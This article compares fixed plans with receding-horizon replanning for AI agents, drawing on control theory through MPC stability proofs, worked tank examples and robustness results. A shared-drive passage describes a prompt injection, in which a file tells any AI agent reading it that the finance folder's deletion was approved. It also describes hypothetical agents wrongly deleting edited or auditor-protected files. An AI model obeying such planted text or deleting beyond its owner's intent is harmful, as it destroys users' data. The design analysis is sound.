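# Re-planning from fresh observations versus committing to fixed plans in agentic AI

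## Fixed plans, replanning and feedback: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions such as opening files, running searches and sending messages. It can plan all its steps at the start and carry them out, or it can replan after seeing the result of each step. Control engineers, who design automatic systems for refineries and aircraft, have studied this choice since the 1960s. They call a plan *open-loop* if the system fixes its actions at the start and carries them out whatever happens. In a *closed loop*, the system uses what it observes during execution to decide what to do next.

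### Clearing a shared drive

Suppose the owner of a company's shared drive tells an agent to delete the duplicate files. At 9 a.m. the agent scans the drive, finds 200 files that exactly match another file, and lists one copy from each pair for deletion. If it then works down the list without checking the drive again, it is running an open-loop plan. This is quick, and it does no harm as long as the files don't change. But at 10 a.m. a colleague opens one of the listed copies and adds a page of figures. The file is no longer a duplicate, but it is still on the list, so the agent deletes the only copy of the new page.

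An agent that compares each pair again just before deleting would find the difference and keep both files. It is relying on *state feedback*, meaning observations of the world used to revise the plan.

At eleven the owner learns that an auditor wants last year's project folder kept exactly as it is, duplicates included. Nothing on the drive has changed, so scanning it won't reveal this. The agent finds out only if the owner tells it or it asks. Instructions, approvals and ratings from a person are *goal feedback*, which revises what the agent aims at. *Re-anchoring* is the step in which the agent updates or confirms its goal from such signals. An agent may have plenty of one kind of feedback and none of the other. If it re-checked the drive perfectly but got no goal feedback, it would still delete the duplicates the auditor wants kept.

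Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use separate symbols for an agent's observations, y(t), and the signals it receives from people or other agents, r(t). A third symbol, ζ(t), stands for a "goal descriptor", which they liken to the reference that an ordinary controller tracks, such as the set temperature on a thermostat. The agent computes ζ(t) from its observations, memory, tool outputs and the human signals together, so the equations allow an observation to change the goal.

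The shared drive shows why this is a weakness. One of the files contains a sentence telling any AI agent that reads it that the owner has also approved the removal of the finance folder. The agent receives this sentence as state feedback, but it is worded like goal feedback. Planting such text is known as *prompt injection*, and some designers respond by having the agent fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. An agent that reopens every file before acting gives such text more chances to influence it than an agent with a fixed list does. Feedback can also be false by accident. A drive that synchronises slowly may show a file as missing when it hasn't synchronised yet, which an engineer would treat as measurement noise.

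Goal feedback is further complicated because the person is part of the loop. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) models how the system's outputs change the person's beliefs and later actions, which then change the system. An owner who sees the message "199 safe deletions remaining, continue?" answers based on the information the agent selected. Ratings create a similar but slower loop. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences, as a control loop with the model as the system and human feedback as the signal.

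### The receding-horizon loop

Between the fixed list and the agent that thinks only about its next deletion lies a compromise that engineers use widely. In *receding-horizon replanning* a system plans several steps ahead, executes only the first part of the plan, observes, and plans again. *Model predictive control* (MPC) is the branch of control engineering that does this with an explicit model and an explicit cost. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, gives the basic loop, which comes to this:

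1. Measure the current state x of the system.
2. Use a model, x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), to predict where any sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) would lead, and find the sequence with the lowest total cost that respects all the limits on states and inputs.
3. Apply the first input, u(0), and drop the rest.
4. Let one time step pass, then return to step 1.

The total cost has the form

$$J_N = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x(j),u(j)) + F(x(N)).$$

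The stage cost ℓ penalizes each step, and grows as the state moves away from the target. The terminal cost F penalizes the state where the plan ends, and some designs leave it out. The *planning horizon*, N, is the number of steps each plan covers. The *control horizon*, m, is the number of steps the system executes before it replans, and in Grüne's loop m is 1.

On the shared drive, an agent with N = 20 and m = 5 would plan its next twenty deletions, carry out five, scan the drive again, and plan another twenty based on what it found. If N and m were both 200, the agent would simply follow the fixed list.

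Each plan in this loop is open-loop on its own, but replanning adds feedback because every new plan starts from a new measurement. *MPC Part I*, the lecture notes of Jones, Borrelli and Morari (2015), states, "Receding horizon strategy introduces feedback." The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the later inputs in a plan are predictions and "not commitments to future actions". A controller of this kind can therefore plan far ahead without having to carry out the whole plan.

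Grüne credits the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi and notes that others reinvented it several times during the 1960s, but with little effect because computers were too slow. It became practical in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes move slowly enough for a computer to finish its calculations in time. In *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, Skogestad and Adams (2025) trace the industrial version to Charles Cutler, whose 1969 thesis proposal already called for planning future moves and using feedback to correct errors in the predictions. Cutler tested it in 1973, when a strike at Shell's New Orleans refinery left the staff running the plant. He was process manager of the catalytic cracking unit and wrote the program during the three or four months he spent locked in. Shell engineers presented the method in 1979 and published it in 1980.

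Engineers who build such loops care most about *stability* and *robustness*. A system is stable if it stays near its target after a small push and then returns to it. Its robustness is the amount of model error, disturbance or measurement noise it can take before it loses stability. Control theorists have proved that receding-horizon loops are stable under certain conditions, but frequent replanning alone does not meet those conditions.

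Replanning can go wrong on the shared drive when the agent has two almost equally good plans, such as gathering all surviving files under "Projects" or gathering them under "Archive". The agent plans again after each move, and a small change can make the other plan look better, so it starts moving files back. If this keeps happening, the job never ends, even though each decision looks sensible by itself. A common remedy is a *switching threshold*, a margin by which a new plan must beat the current one before the agent switches.

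### Where the parts of the loop sit in a language-model agent

The comparison between MPC and language-model agents works part by part, though some parts fit better than others.

| Part | Refinery controller | Shared-drive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Equations that predict how a temperature responds to a valve | What the language model has learned to expect from a deletion |
| Cost | A formula an engineer wrote down | No formula, only preferences that come from training and the wording of the request |
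| Measurement | Sensor readings | Directory listings, file contents, error messages |
| Target | A set temperature | "Clear the duplicates", as the agent interprets it |
| Limits | Valve ranges, maximum pressures | "Never delete the only copy", if somebody thought to state it |

Bajcsy and Fisac usefully distinguish people's values, which they treat as the objective to optimise, from people's needs, which they treat as hard constraints that must hold at all times. For example, a tidy drive would be a value and keeping at least one copy of every file would be a need, so no gain in tidiness should justify deleting a file's only copy.

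Measurement is less straightforward than the table suggests, because a language model only receives and produces text and has no direct access to the drive. The software around it, which developers call the *harness*, runs the commands, collects the results and selects what goes into the model's next input. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model by itself is open-loop and that the harness closes the loop. It even describes recovery from errors as a property of the harness and not of the model. This seems a little strong, since a capable model with a directory-listing tool can check the drive again without being told to, although it still needs the harness to provide the tool and return the result.

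*LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) takes the comparison furthest in practice. It treats a language model that writes a plan as approximately minimising an unstated planning cost, and then makes that cost explicit. The model proposes several plans, a simulator predicts where each leads, a cost function scores them, and the system executes part of the best one before replanning. In one test, the system had to push a weight on a spring to a given position and stop it there. Each plan covered three steps, of which the system executed two. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, proposed a single plan, the cost averaged 8.21 times that of the exact MPC solution. With fifteen proposals to choose from, the ratio fell to 1.30.

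Maher also tried trip planning, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 14.5% with a single attempt to 44.6% with seven rounds of revision. The feedback came from a program that checked each itinerary against the stated constraints, so this result supports revision against a reliable checker but provides little evidence about fresh observations of a changing world. In both tests, the cost or the checker came from outside the language model.

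### Two common agent designs

Most current agents follow one of two patterns, or a mixture of them. In the first, the agent reasons, acts and observes in turn. This pattern is usually called ReAct, after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model produces both actions and "thoughts". An action, such as a search or a move in a text-based game, affects the environment and brings back an observation. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads at the next step. *ReAct* illustrates the pattern with a cook who finds there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead. A shared-drive agent of this type would note that two files look identical, compare them, read the result, delete one, and move on to the next pair.

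Seeing the result of every step did not guarantee progress. Yao and colleagues examined failed attempts at question answering with PaLM-540B, a Google model, and found that it sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted such cases among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failures. There is also some doubt about the source of the early gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced them to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts and actions. Both findings concern older models that learned this pattern from a few examples in the prompt, and neither settles how well it works for current agents.

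In the other pattern, the agent first writes out the full sequence of actions, and the harness then runs it. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) calls this full-horizon planning, in contrast to ReAct's single-step horizon, and reports that tight think-act-observe loops remain a common default. In the paper's version of full-horizon planning, a failed step triggers a new plan, and the agent then draws on the same record of actions and observations that a step-by-step agent would have had at that point. The paper argues that the two designs use the same feedback at different times.

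This is reasonable for their tasks, which involve answering questions from databases and documents, but applying it to the shared drive takes some care. Replanning on failure protects an agent only against changes that make a step fail. If the agent deletes a file that a colleague edited an hour ago, the deletion produces no error, so nothing triggers a new plan, and the agent never records the observation that would have shown the problem.

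A ReAct agent has a control horizon of one, and an agent that plans first and meets no failure has a control horizon as long as the task. According to *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), the control horizon is "often an afterthought" in work on language-model planners for robots. MPC differs from both patterns because it looks many steps ahead and still replans after each step. A ReAct agent may write a long plan in one of its thoughts, but it doesn't have to compare that plan with others or predict where it leads. The agent described in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) is closer to MPC because it uses a learned model of its environment to evaluate several candidate actions before it takes one.

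### How far control theorems carry over

The weight on the spring has equations of motion and a cost that Maher wrote down, but a shared drive with an owner has neither. The standard stability results, as Grüne presents them, assume a stage cost that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, and a model close enough to the real system that an engineer may ignore the difference. Nobody can write a formula for how far a drive is from what its owner wants. One could count the remaining duplicates, but the count would fall just as steadily while the agent was removing duplicates from the auditor's folder. Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty. They define a stable agent run as one whose expected distance from the goal never grows, and leave the choice of distance measure to whoever applies the definition.

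Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, attribute the problem to the type of system. Control theory developed around systems that engineers describe with explicit equations, whereas a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. They want AI engineers to borrow from control theory, but argue that its methods can be transferred directly only to a limited extent and that terms such as stability and robustness first need new general definitions.

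Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, are more hopeful about the tools but just as cautious about the guarantees. They match a language model's faults with faults that control engineers already know how to analyse: slow inference acts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a disturbance. From this they derive that if the underlying system is already stable against disturbed inputs, and large model errors are improbable enough, the whole system stays within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. They call this result "a design template, not a theorem", and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Their template also relies on a fast, proven controller beneath the language model. Robots and power grids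 can have one, but an agent that deletes files usually acts directly on the drive without one.

Eslami and Yu prove theorems about agents that change their own strategies and goals, given bounds on how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches and how long its delays last. They concede that those bounds may be difficult to check for language models. They also set the term for ambiguity in what people say to zero, although much of the trouble on the shared drive begins with that ambiguity. Firmer guarantees seem to require a narrower agent. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) lists one proposal with a formal stability certificate, which covers a fixed rule that picks tools from a finite catalogue. The paper offers no equally strong guarantee for its own method, because that method controls a language model, whose outputs are random.

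A control theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the shared-drive agent, but an engineer can use its assumptions as a checklist: how old the agent's information about a file is when it deletes the file, how badly it can misread a request before the damage is serious, whether the target stays the same from one plan to the next, and who can change it. Stability also assumes that the system can return to its target after a disturbance, and a permanently deleted file cannot be recovered. Keeping deleted files in a trash folder for thirty days makes some recovery possible, whatever N and m the designers choose.

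## A controller that replans at every step

Receding-horizon replanning is easiest to follow on a system whose state is a single number. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lectures for engineers, uses one that could describe a storage tank. The state x is the height of the level above its target, and the input u is the amount a pump adds or removes in one time step:

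$$x^+ = x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

Here x⁺ is the state one step later. The stage cost is ½(x² + u²), the terminal cost is ½x², the planning horizon N is 2 and the control horizon m is 1.

### Working the example by hand

Suppose the tank starts at x = 1. The controller looks for the two inputs that minimise

$$\tfrac12\left[1 + u(0)^2 + (1+u(0))^2 + u(1)^2 + (1+u(0)+u(1))^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative for each input to zero gives two equations, 3u(0) + u(1) = −2 and u(0) + 2u(1) = −1. The solution is u(0) = −0.6 and u(1) = −0.2, with a predicted path of 1, 0.4, 0.2. For any starting point x with |x| at most 5/3, the same calculation gives the plan (−0.6x, −0.2x). For larger |x|, the first input stays at the pump's limit of 1.

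The controller applies −0.6, measures a level of 0.4 and replans. The new plan is −0.24, then −0.08. The old plan had −0.2 for this step. Nothing unexpected happened, but the action changed because the new plan extends one step further than the old one. Replanning at every step therefore amounts to the rule u = −0.6x, which leaves 40% of the error each time: 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064. The fixed plan brings the level to 0.2 and leaves it there.

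With a correct model, the difference is modest. Suppose instead that the true system is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so an uncorrected error grows by a fifth at every step, but the controller still plans with the old model. Replanning gives x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.6x = 0.6x, so the error still shrinks toward zero. Starting from x = 1, the fixed plan gives 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 after one step and 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52 after two. After that, the error is no longer corrected and grows by a fifth at every step.

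| Step | Replanning at every step | Fixed two-step plan, then no action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 3.2 |

This comparison slightly understates what a fixed plan can do, because the plan here does nothing after its second step. A longer plan does better, but even the ideal plan of unlimited length, computed once from the wrong model, leaves an error of about 2.2 after twelve steps. The error keeps growing because any remaining error increases by a fifth at each step, and a fixed plan cannot respond to it.

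No amount of replanning can bring the level back once |x| exceeds 5, because the pump can move it by at most 1 per step and the growth of 0.2x is larger than that. With the pump at its limit, a tank that starts at 6 still goes to 6.2 and then 6.44.

### The stability proof

One calculation settles the matter for a single-number system. For larger systems engineers need a general argument, and the usual one relies on a *Lyapunov function*. This is a quantity V(x), computed from the state, that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, grows with the distance from it, and falls at every step until the system arrives. In symbols,

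$$a(|x|) \le V(x) \le b(|x|), \qquad V(x^+) \le V(x) - c(|x|),$$

where a, b and c are continuous functions that start at zero and increase without limit. If such a function exists, the system is stable.

The proof in Rawlings's lectures takes as its Lyapunov function the cost of the best plan from x, written V_N(x). It needs two things from the designer: the terminal cost F and a *terminal set*, a region around the target in which every plan has to end. Inside this region the designer must know a safe step, κ(x), that respects the input limits, keeps the system inside the region, and satisfies

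$$F(f(x,\kappa(x))) \le F(x) - \ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

In words, the safe step must lower the terminal cost by at least as much as the step itself costs. The rest of the proof is bookkeeping:

1. At state x the controller finds the best plan u(0), …, u(N−1), with predicted states x(1), …, x(N). The last of these lies in the terminal set.
2. It applies u(0). If the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1).
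3. The rest of the old plan, u(1), …, u(N−1), is still available and leads to x(N). Adding the safe step κ(x(N)) at the end makes it a full plan of N steps that again ends in the terminal set.
4. This carried-forward plan costs

$$V_N(x) - \ell(x,u(0)) - F(x(N)) + \ell(x(N),\kappa(x(N))) + F(f(x(N),\kappa(x(N)))).$$

5. By the condition on the safe step, the last three terms add up to zero or less. The carried-forward plan therefore costs at most V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).
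6. The controller now chooses the best plan from x(1), which can't cost more than one plan that it could have chosen. So

$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - \ell(x,u(0)).$$

The cost of the best plan thus falls at each step by at least the stage cost just incurred. The stage costs therefore add up to no more than the initial value of V_N, so they must shrink towards zero, and the distance to the target must shrink with them. The proof also needs the upper bound b, which ensures that small errors can be corrected at low cost. Rawlings remarks that this is the most involved part.

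The tank example does not meet the condition on the safe step. With a terminal cost of ½x², the condition becomes (x + u)² + u² ≤ 0, which holds only at the target. The controller is still stable, because V_N falls from 0.8x² to 0.128x² at each step, but the general proof doesn't cover it. Doubling the terminal cost to x² allows the condition to be met, with the interval from −1 to 1 as the terminal set and u = −x as the safe step.

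With that change, the first plan from x = 1 is −0.625, then −0.25, with a cost of 0.8125. The first step accounts for 0.695 of this and brings the level to 0.375. From there, the carried-forward plan is −0.25, then the safe step of −0.125. Its cost is 0.117, exactly what remained of the original 0.8125. The best new plan has a slightly lower cost of 0.114.

A terminal condition requires a plan to end in a particular region, and such a plan may not exist. With a terminal set from −1 to 1 and two steps of at most 1 each, the tank controller can only start from levels between −3 and 3. Rawlings also discusses a system with two state variables and one input, in which x₁ changes by u and x₂ by u³, and requires every plan to end exactly at the target. The controller can reach the target in one step only from points on a single curve, in two steps from part of the plane, and in three from anywhere.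 A longer planning horizon makes the terminal condition easier to meet but requires a larger calculation at every step.

### Planners that do not find the best plan

Step 6 relies on the controller finding the best plan at each step, and a reasonable plan is not enough. For nonlinear systems, the optimisation can have several local solutions, and the software may run out of time before it finds a good one.

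If the planner for the tank always postpones action by one step, the tank never reaches the target, even though every plan does. From x = 1, the planner proposes doing nothing now and applying −1 at the next step. This plan is valid, ends exactly at the target, and has a cost of 1.5. The controller executes only the first step, which is to do nothing, so the level stays at 1. The planner then proposes the same plan again, and this repeats at every step.

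Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, give a rule that excludes this. The controller keeps the rest of its old plan, adds the safe step, and uses the result as a *warm start* (a starting guess) for the next search. The new plan must respect the limits, end in the terminal set and cost no more than the warm start, but it need not be optimal. If the search finds nothing better, the controller uses the warm start. Very close to the target, the plan must also cost no more than the terminal cost at the current state, which prevents large inputs when the error is almost zero. Allan and colleagues prove stability under these rules for any search method, however poor.

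In the tank example, after a step of doing nothing, the warm start is to apply −1 immediately and then 0, which costs 1. The procrastinating plan still costs 1.5, so the rule rejects it and the tank moves.

The guarantee therefore requires the planner to remember the old plan and compare it with the new one using the same cost function. A planner that starts from scratch after every observation does neither, even if each of its plans is good. In a system such as Maher's LLMPC, where a cost function scores several plans proposed by a language model, a designer could meet both requirements by always including the rest of the old plan among the candidates. The terminal condition would be harder to meet, since it requires a region in which a safe step is already known. A design without an explicit cost function has no basis for comparing the plans.

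Allan and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates small enough disturbances, whereas some nonlinear MPC designs that are stable without disturbances fail under arbitrarily small ones. The safe step moves the end of the plan from the edge of the terminal set to its interior, which leaves some room for error. They do not put strict limits on the state, because a small disturbance can push a path that just cleared an obstacle into it, invalidating the old plan. Their controller instead applies a heavy penalty for crossing such a limit.

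### When the model is wrong

A wrong model breaks step 2 of the proof. The system arrives somewhere other than x(1), and the carried-forward plan costs more from there than the controller expected. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, a report on errors of this kind, write the damage as an extra term:

$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - \ell(x,u(0)) + \left[J_N(x^+,\tilde u) - J_N(x(1),\tilde u)\right].$$

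Here ũ is the carried-forward plan, and the bracket is the difference between its cost from the actual state and its cost from the predicted state. The cost still falls as long as the bracket is smaller than the stage cost, which leaves a margin for error whose size depends on the system.

For the tank, Kuntz and Rawlings keep the model x⁺ = x + u but let the true system be x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, so the pump can be stronger or weaker than modeled. With u = −0.6x, the error shrinks whenever θ lies between −1 and 7/3. A pump with a tenth of the modeled strength still brings the level to its target, but slowly. One with three times the modeled strength also does so, after some overshooting.

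When θ is below −1, the pump works in the wrong direction, so each correction increases the error and the level moves further and further from the target. When θ is above 7/3, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. For example, with θ = 3, a level of 0.5 becomes −0.7, then 0.98, then −1.37. The limit on the pump eventually stops the growth, and the level then swings between about +2 and −2 indefinitely. The swing continues because the controller replans at every step, even though its measurements are perfect. A fixed plan would have missed the target once, by about as much, and then stopped.

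Kuntz and Rawlings distinguish *robust* stability, in which the system ends up within some distance of the target that depends on the size of the error, from *strong* stability, in which it reaches the target despite the error. They prove that strong stability holds for small enough errors if, in addition to the usual terminal conditions, the target remains a resting point of the real system, the equations are smooth, and the costs are quadratic, like those of the tank. Under these conditions the bracket shrinks as fast as the stage cost when the system nears the target, so it never outweighs that cost.

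The first of the three conditions is easy to violate. If a leak adds 0.3 to the tank at every step and the model omits it, the rule u = −0.6x brings the level to 0.5 and holds it there, because the correction and the leak cancel at that level. Replanning with the same model doesn't change this. The usual remedy is for the controller to estimate the leak from its repeated errors and add it to the model.

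Smoothness also matters. Kuntz and Rawlings construct a system whose next state is the square root of the tank's next state, with the same sign. If the input's strength is off by θ, the controller pushes the state away from the target whenever the state is within |θ| of it. A 25% error therefore leaves the system 0.25 from the target, and measuring more often does not help.

Kuntz and Rawlings also simulated a pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance, with a planning horizon of 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The controller coped with air resistance that its model ignored. When they raised the motor's true strength to 14, while leaving it at 5 in the model, the pendulum's motion became severely underdamped, meaning it swung back and forth for a long time before settling. When they reduced the strength far enough, the motor could no longer overcome gravity. These margins are specific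 to this pendulum. For systems with several inputs, they cite known examples in which an arbitrarily small error in the input strengths destabilises the loop.

### Replanning compared with never replanning

The stability results cover whether a system reaches its target, but not whether replanning has a lower expected cost than the best fixed plan when chance plays a part. One form of replanning, *open-loop feedback control*, never has a higher expected cost than that plan. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) describe the procedure. At each step, the controller calculates the probability of each possible state from everything it has observed. It then finds the fixed sequence of inputs for the remaining steps that has the lowest expected cost, as if it would make no more observations. It applies the first input and repeats the process at the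 next step.

If J_OLFC is the expected cost of this procedure and J_OL that of the best fixed plan, the result is

$$J_{\text{OLFC}} \le J_{\text{OL}}.$$

The notes credit the proof to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (Lauri and Ritala, 2015) uses the same result for robots that explore a partly unknown area. After an observation, the controller can still follow the rest of the old plan, and the expected cost of doing so, averaged over all possible observations, is unchanged. For each observation, the controller either keeps the rest of the plan or finds something better, so replanning can lower this average but can't raise it. The same holds at every later step.

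The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The model gives the right probabilities for disturbances and for observations.
- The controller updates these probabilities correctly and finds the best fixed sequence each time.
- Every plan runs to the same final step. A receding horizon, which always looks N steps ahead, does not fit this, and the notes mention an example in which lengthening such a horizon makes the controller worse.
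- Observing and replanning are free and take no time.
- The cost stays the same throughout, so nobody changes the goal halfway.

It is also about averages, so in a single run the controller may react to a misleading observation and do worse than if it had kept to its plan.

Most MPC in practice replaces every uncertain quantity with one typical value and plans as if that value were certain. The guarantee does not cover this simpler method, which can do strictly worse than the best fixed plan, according to the lecture notes. For example, a driver can take the main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a shortcut over a drawbridge. The shortcut takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, when the bridge is up. A planner that considers only typical days, when the bridge is down, chooses the shortcut and averages 26 minutes, so it does worse than the best fixed plan,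 which is to take the main road. Replanning at the bridge doesn't help, because there is no room to turn round.

Even where the guarantee holds, it is weak. It compares replanning only with a fixed plan, which is often a very poor standard when there are disturbances, and the notes express doubt that the result is "terribly exciting". An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows how much reward a replanning agent can still miss. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it starts with down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one place, moving up earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed.

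A fixed plan that starts with up is right half the time and earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. Open-loop feedback control makes the same calculation, so it goes down, observes, replans and earns 20. A planner that also observes after every move, but takes into account when choosing its first move that it will see where it lands, goes up and earns 30 every time.

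An action changes both the state and what the controller can learn, which control theorists call the *dual effect*. Open-loop feedback control ignores later observations when it plans, so it never acts just to gain information. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), it is therefore suboptimal in general, except for linear systems with Gaussian noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) explains that a planner that accounts for its later observations can't do worse than a fixed plan, because it can always copy that plan. Finding the best such planner usually takes far too much computation, so engineers settle for a suboptimal one.

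A controller can get much of the benefit of feedback without computing a complete new plan at every step. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers systems with small random disturbances, where a controller can keep to one plan, add a correction in proportion to how far the system has strayed from the planned path, and replan only when it has strayed a long way. The loss compared with the optimum is of the order of ε⁴, where ε is the size of the disturbances. For the tank, the correction could be to pump out an extra 0.6 for every unit by which the level exceeds the planned one. The planner in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) estimates how much its future observations are worth at each point and leaves them out of the calculation where they are worth less than a set threshold.

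### Short horizons without a terminal cost

Terminal sets and safe steps are awkward to construct, and many industrial controllers do without them. The proof above then fails, because the controller may not be able to extend the old plan at a low enough cost. With a planning horizon of 1 and no terminal cost, for example, the tank controller minimises ½(x² + u²) over u alone, so it chooses an input of zero every time it replans.

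A controller needs a longer planning horizon when correcting an error carries a larger penalty. Suppose a machine incurs a penalty of 1 for each step it is off target, and returning it to the target takes one step with a penalty of 5. A controller that looks four steps ahead compares a total penalty of 4 for waiting with 5 for acting, so it waits. At the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again. With a planning horizon of six or more steps, it acts immediately.

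Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, turn this into a general bound. They were interested in controllers that send commands over unreliable networks. Such a controller transmits a sequence of inputs, and the machine follows it until the next message arrives. The control horizon m is then often longer than 1, and they wanted to know how this affects stability.

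Their bound rests on a number α that satisfies

$$V_N(x(0)) \ge V_N(x(m)) + \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \ell(x(k),u(k)).$$

The sum is the cost the controller incurs during the m steps before it replans, and the cost of its next plan is guaranteed to be lower by at least α times that sum. The terminal conditions in Rawlings's proof ensure that α is at least 1. Any α above zero is enough for stability, and it limits the total cost of running the controller forever to at most 1/α times the lowest possible. If α is zero or negative, the bound guarantees nothing.

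The other quantity, γ, measures the overshoot in cost that a correction may involve. In the simplest case that Grüne and colleagues treat, the controller can always bring the system to its target in one step, and that step costs at most γ times the smallest stage cost possible in the current state. For the machine above, γ is 5. With no extra weight on the last step of the plan, their formula becomes

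$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma-1)^N}{\left(\gamma^{N-m}-(\gamma-1)^{N-m}\right)\left(\gamma^m-(\gamma-1)^m\right)}.$$

Take γ = 5 and N = 8. The numerator is 4⁸ = 65,536. If the controller replans at every step, the denominator is 5⁷ − 4⁷ = 61,741, and α is about −0.06. If it executes four steps before replanning, the denominator is (5⁴ − 4⁴)² = 136,161, and α is about 0.52. The controller is then guaranteed to be stable, and its total cost is at most about 1.9 times the optimum.

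| Steps executed before replanning (m) | α for γ = 5, N = 8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 7 | −0.06 |

By this measure, replanning at every step and executing almost the whole plan are the worst choices. One possible explanation is that, without a terminal cost, a plan can leave high-cost actions just beyond its last step. A controller that replans at every step moves the end of the plan forward each time and may keep postponing those actions, whereas one that executes half its plan before replanning at least completes the actions in that half.

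The symmetry in the table holds for every system in Grüne and colleagues' framework when the last step has no extra weight. They prove the rise towards the middle for systems whose error can be made to shrink exponentially and for systems that need at most two steps to reach the target, but they give counterexamples among slower systems. If a correction involves no overshoot, the control horizon does not affect α.

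Lengthening the planning horizon to 9 also solves the problem, giving α ≈ 0.19 with replanning at every step. So does keeping N at 8 and doubling the weight on the last step of the plan, a mild form of terminal cost, which gives 0.25. As γ grows, the planning horizon needed for a guarantee grows like γ ln γ for a controller that replans at every step, but only like 1.4γ for one that executes half of each plan. A longer control horizon therefore helps most when the controller can't compute long plans.

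The bound is a worst case over all systems with the same γ, so −0.06 does not mean that a particular controller is unstable. The machine that costs 1 per step works with a horizon of 8. In the tank, moving to the target in one step costs twice the smallest possible stage cost, so γ is 2, and for N = 2 and m = 1 the formula gives α = 0, which guarantees nothing. Yet the tank's controller without a terminal cost halves the error at every step and has an α of 0.9. But the bound for m = 1 can't be improved without knowing more about the system, and whenever it is negative, some system that meets the assumptions fails to settle.

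Simulations gave mixed support for longer control horizons. Grüne and colleagues simulated a nonlinear pendulum on a cart with a planning horizon of 70 steps. They estimated a negative α when the controller executed one to four steps before replanning and a positive α when it executed more. For a model of a rotating arm on a platform, longer control horizons hardly helped, and the total cost rose.

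All of this assumes an exact model and no disturbances. Grüne and colleagues note that a system that runs for longer without feedback may suffer if either assumption fails, and their bound does not measure that risk. The original tank controller, with its terminal cost and its plan of −0.6x followed by −0.2x, illustrates the risk. Suppose the real error would grow by half at every step without input, so that x⁺ = 1.5x + u, while the model still assumes no growth. If the controller replans after each step, the error shrinks to 0.9 of its previous size, and the level slowly settles. If it executes both inputs before measuring again, the error is 1.15 times as large after every two steps, and the level drifts away until the pump can no longer hold it.

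## A simulated vehicle that reconsiders too often

Replanning at every step helped the storage tank's controller cope with a wrong model, but the tank had only one target level. Frequent replanning is riskier for a vehicle that can succeed by passing an obstacle on either side. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues (2007), in *Hybrid MPC*, studied such a vehicle with noisy position readings. They found that the more often the vehicle replans, the smaller the measurement errors that can stop it from settling on a side.

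### One target and two targets

The analysis starts with a vehicle that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. Its controller measures the position and issues a command every δ units of time, so the vehicle travels at most δ between measurements. The controller has no memory, so each command depends only on the latest measurement. Standard MPC works this way because it solves the planning problem from scratch at each measurement.

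With a single target, the controller can steer straight towards it. A wrong reading sends the vehicle slightly off course, but the step still brings it closer as long as the error is no more than half the true distance. The vehicle ends up within a distance of the target that is proportional to the largest error. Tuna and colleagues show that this holds however small δ is, so fast replanning does no harm when there is only one target.

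Now suppose there are two targets, A and B, and reaching either counts as success. Without noise, every starting position leads to one of them, and a line separates the positions that lead to A from those that lead to B. Suppose the vehicle is on A's side, less than δ from the line.

1. Some point on B's side is less than δ away from the vehicle. An error smaller than δ can make the reading show that point instead of the true position.
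2. The controller issues the command for that point, which would keep a vehicle there on B's side.
3. The real vehicle carries out the command from its true position. If it crosses the line, it is still within δ of it, because it moves less than δ.
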